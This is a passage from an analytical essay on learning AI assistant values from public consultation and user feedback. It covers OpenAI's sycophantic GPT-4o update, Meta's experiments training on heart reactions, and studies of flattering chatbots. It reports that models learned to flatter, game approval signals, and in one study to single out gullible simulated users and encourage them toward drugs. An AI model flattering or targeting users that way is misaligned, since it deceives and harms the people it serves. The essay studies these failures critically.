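There is also some evidence that people want a say. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered American voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide the future of AI development, not Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed, and few people would side with billionaires over the public. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. They may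 like public control without wanting to spend time voting on rules for chatbots.

Developers can reply that a flawed sample of the public is better than none. Anthropic admitted in a policy memo on its 2023 exercise that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models, with little opportunity for others to contribute. CIP argued that public input is crucial because AI will influence how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Even 1,000 imperfectly chosen people are likely to raise objections that a few dozen employees had not considered. That is a good reason to listen to them, but a weaker reason to claim that the public has approved the result.

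### How far to trust an organiser's report

Critics can also object that developers choose which results to act on, which can turn a consultation into what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". A developer can reply that it remains responsible for any harm, and that a small group of participants might support a dangerous rule. OpenAI released its participants' responses, so outsiders can look for proposals it overlooked.

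An organiser's report is good evidence that a procedure is workable. Anthropic showed that people outside the company could supply the principles for a constitution, and that a model trained on it could be as helpful as one trained on the company's own. Outsiders can recount the votes because Anthropic released the data from before and after its editing. Anthropic also reported a mistake in its training prompts and a chatbot that apologised when someone wrote "hey". These admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent such problems.

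It is much harder to learn from such a report whether the public changed the company's mind. OpenAI was already planning some changes when it reviewed the survey's results, and it might have adopted some of the proposals anyway. It could have helped readers judge the survey's effect by recording its planned revisions beforehand and comparing them with what it did afterwards. Readers also can't tell how many consultations companies have run without publishing them, and a company whose participants rejected its rules would have less reason to write a report.

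It is easier to check whether the participants would recognise their views in the new rules, because OpenAI could show them the final wording. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not do this, although 685 participants returned for the CoVal test.

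## What happens when deployed systems learn from their own users

Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's consultations judged an assistant for a study, but a developer can also learn from people who use the assistant for their own purposes. The woman who sends the message about loss knows whether a prayer would comfort her, so nobody else has to judge on her behalf. The developer can pool all users' reactions to train one model for everyone, or use each person's reactions to adapt the assistant to that person.

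Users also notice things that other judges miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares replies that a language model revised using the user's feedback with replies it revised without it. The feedback helped the model fix more problems, yet AI judges often preferred the replies revised without it. A developer that relied on those judges could wrongly conclude that user feedback wasn't useful.

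### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

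OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

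Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the users' signal 0.1, the frank reply wins by 0.9 to 0.3. With the same scores but weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users who had liked the model and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The company had used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check couldn't catch a model that had learned to win approval.

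OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of a user, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. The episode is therefore better evidence that users' approval failed as a safety check than that their ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

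### Who rates a reply

Few users rate an assistant's messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's assistant gave a heart ("Love") reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions were concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

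*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users leave feedback when a reply delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. Suppose an assistant writes 80,000 good replies and 20,000 bad ones, and users rate 1% of the good replies and 8% of the bad. The developer gets 800 thumbs up and 1,600 thumbs down, so only a third of the ratings are positive although four-fifths of the replies were good. In a deployed system the paper cites, the ratings implied a quality of 34%, while a corrected estimate, which depends on its own assumptions, was 83%.

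When a system learns subjective preferences from users' reactions, people who react more often have more influence. Suppose half of users want a religious reply to the message about loss and half want a secular one. Devout users give a heart to 3 in every 1,000 religious replies, while secular users give a heart to 1 in every 1,000 secular replies. A model trained to get hearts would learn to offer everyone a prayer, because prayers get three times as many.

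Votes on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have the same weakness, because visitors choose whether to take part. There is little public evidence of how their ages, countries or beliefs compare with those of ordinary users, so nobody can reweight the votes with confidence.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on such reactions. They trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's assistant, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict the probability that a reply would receive one. The model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant closely tracked the change in hearts when real users tried each version, with a correlation of 0.95.

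The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three used the same reward signals for helpfulness and safety, but the heart signal had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight of the heart signal | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
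|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger increase amounts to 280 more hearts per million prompts. The smaller one is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many of them. Accounting for that would widen the margin, perhaps enough to include zero.

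The model became more cheerful, and it also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. This is a problem because an assistant should ask questions when it needs to know what a user wants, such as what would comfort a mourner.

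Because Meta assigned users at random, this experiment gives much firmer evidence about cause than the GPT-4o episode does. It also shows that the damage depends on the weight. Han and colleagues thought a weight of 0.1 struck a reasonable balance.

### Approval now and regret later

A user may approve of a reply that she would not endorse later. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives to a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing version felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

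The experiments had no neutral version, so participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a comparison closer to a developer's real choice. They had 1,510 people discuss decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more supportive. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% favoured what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more supportive one.

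People rated the chatbot with the extra support 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference could easily be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot's bias didn't entrench people's views. After using it, people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used a chatbot, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered.

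Both results can be true. People may want about as much support as current assistants already give, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. Training on approval would then not increase flattery without limit, but it would make flattery harder for a developer to reduce. The two studies also covered different situations. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, money depended on the answer, and an investment is easier to discuss calmly than a fight with one's sister.

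Users also differ in the support they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' posts about ChatGPT's flattery. Some thought its constant agreement made its feedback meaningless, while others defended the agreement, including one who wrote as a mental health professional.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to search real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

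Among conversations that users had rated, the researchers found that those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. But it was well below average where users had acted on the AI system's words or judgments and showed signs of regret. For example, some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and later felt it wasn't really theirs. These low ratings are unsurprising, because the classifier often identified such cases by the regret itself. They still show that a rating can depend on whether the user gives it before or after finding out what the advice led to.

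A developer doesn't have to train its model directly on users' raw approval. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this sort of overreach. Picking by its scores didn't much change how often replies overreached, so the reward model didn't favour such replies as users seemed to, but it didn't correct for that preference either.

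Pooled training can even produce a model that treats users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs, and the 2% who were gullible gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. Because the users were simulated and the researchers designed the setting to reward this behaviour, the result shows that training on approval can cause it but doesn't measure how often that happens.

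### How personalisation works

*Personalisation* means adapting the system to each user. The simplest way is to store an instruction. A user writes once that she is Catholic and likes short replies, and the software adds this text to each of her requests. With *memory*, the software saves details from earlier conversations and adds them to later requests when they seem relevant. Neither method retrains the model, and the user can often read and correct what the software has stored.

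A developer can also train a reward model that takes the user into account. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, start by showing what an ordinary reward model does to people who disagree. It learns one probability for everyone, which is an average over the groups in the data. If a majority makes up a share w of the users, then

error for the minority = w × gap between the groups

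error for the majority = (1 − w) × gap between the groups

Suppose 60% of users are devout and choose the religious reply 80% of the time, while the other 40% are secular and choose it 20% of the time. The model learns the average rate, 56%, which is 24 points too low for devout users and 36 points too high for secular users. If secular users fall to 10% of the total, the model learns 74%, and its error for them grows to 54 points.

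Their remedy is to label each comparison with the person who made it. The system gives each person u a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and combines it with the text of the prompt x and the reply to produce a score r. The usual formula becomes

P(user u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))))

The embeddings have no meaning at first. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the reward model to make each person's recorded choices as probable as possible, so people who choose alike should end up with similar embeddings. If the religious reply scores 2 points higher for one user and 2 points lower for another, the model predicts that the first will choose it 88% of the time and the second 12%. An ordinary reward model that learned from these two users equally would predict 50% for both.

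Li and colleagues tested the method on annotators' comparisons of summaries, using GPT-J, a small and now very old language model. The personalised models matched individual preferences better than ordinary ones did. But users of a live assistant leave far less evidence of what they want than these annotators did.

It is still unclear how much data an assistant needs from each user, but collecting enough is difficult. At the rate Meta observed, someone who receives ten replies a day gives a heart about once every 100 days. Suppose a user wavers when writing about a death, and picks religious replies 73% of the time. After one choice, the developer has a 73% chance of guessing correctly which kind she usually prefers. The developer needs 11 such choices for a 95% chance, and few people will ever write to an assistant about that many deaths.

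A system can learn a user's preferences from less data if it also uses data from similar users. It might assume that people fall into a few clusters, so that a handful of choices is enough to place someone in one. This works only if tastes in one area predict tastes in another, and someone's liking for short recipes may not predict what comforts her in grief. Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues give reason for caution, since demographic details barely helped to predict newcomers' judgments.

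### Benefits, risks and limits

In *Personalisation within bounds*, published before ChatGPT had these features, Kirk and colleagues distinguish three things an assistant might adapt to: a user's values, their tastes in style, and facts about them. They expected adaptation to save users time, give them more control and help groups that a single model serves poorly.

Many of the risks come from the same qualities that make personalization useful. A user can more easily grow dependent on an assistant that suits her better, or mistake it for a person because it seems to understand her. The assistant may also reinforce her biases, or make assumptions about her because of a group she belongs to. For example, it might offer an unwanted prayer to a man who once mentioned going to Mass. Users also do unpaid work when they give feedback. Kirk and colleagues feared that millions of assistants, each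 confirming one person's views, could deepen political divisions across a whole society, as they thought social media had.

They proposed three levels of limits. The examples here apply them to messages about grief.

| Who sets the limit | What kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments or international bodies | Restrictions that no company or user can remove | No assistant may encourage a mourner to kill herself |
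| The company | Further restrictions or requirements of its own choosing | The assistant won't pretend to be the dead person |
| The user | Her own requirements, within the other limits | Always include a prayer |

This arrangement gives the user the final decision about the prayer, where her claim is strongest. It doesn't settle how much the company may forbid. A company could ban all religious language, or let users switch off every warning, and still be within its powers.

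### Questions that personalisation does not settle

If every mourner gets the reply she wants, the developer no longer has to choose between the 55% and the 45%. That is a gain, and for preferences about tone or length it may be enough. Some people would go further and conclude that once each user has her own assistant, the question of whose values to follow disappears.

An assistant that adapts to its user's approval can serve other people worse. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the other person, such as a sister or flatmate, had no part in the conversation, and replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

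Personalisation doesn't remove the gap between what users approve of at the time and what they later judge to be good, either. A reward model trained on one user's thumbs-up ratings may learn which flattery works on her. OpenAI saw that ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse in some cases, but saw no evidence that memory does this in general.

A stored description of a user's preferences is always about the past, which causes a further problem when those preferences change. Suppose a widower chooses comforting replies 20 times in the weeks after his wife's death and then wants only practical help. A system that counts all his choices equally will keep predicting that he wants comfort until he has made 21 practical choices. One that counts only his last three choices will switch after two, but it will also switch back whenever he has a bad evening. The developer sets how quickly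 the system discounts old choices, and so decides how much his earlier wishes count against his present ones.

Somebody also has to choose the default. Li and colleagues' system gives every new user the same generic embedding, learned from the people already in the data, so it again matters who those people were. Even a long-standing user may need a default, for example if she writes about a death and has never mentioned religion before. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities. But OpenAI decides which personalities to offer, and anyone who doesn't choose one gets the default.

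### What live products can show without a control group

Observing real use can establish that something happens and roughly how often, but it is much harder to establish causes this way. Anthropic learned from such observation that people were sending Claude's messages to their partners word for word and regretting it, which no laboratory study would have revealed.

Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The new models might have behaved worse, users might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people might have started leaving ratings. A shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the subjects where risky conversations were most common.

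An improvement in the product could even raise the share of rated conversations that are risky. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations, of which 8,000 are complaints about errors and 100 are risky. If a better model cuts the complaints to 3,000 and nothing else changes, users rate 5,000 conversations, of which 100 are still risky. The risky share has doubled from 1% to 2%, although nobody is worse off.

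The higher ratings for risky conversations have the same limitation. Nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful reply to the same message, and each rating covered a whole conversation, not a particular reply. A developer could find out by giving a more careful version to a random half of the users who consent. It would also need to choose the right measure, because OpenAI's A/B test had a comparison group and still failed to detect the flattery. Asking both groups a month later whether the advice had served them well would take longer than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the answers would better reflect what users endorse.

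The follow-up would have to include people who had stopped using the product. A mourner who closes the app leaves no rating, whether she closed it because a reply offended her or because she got what she needed.
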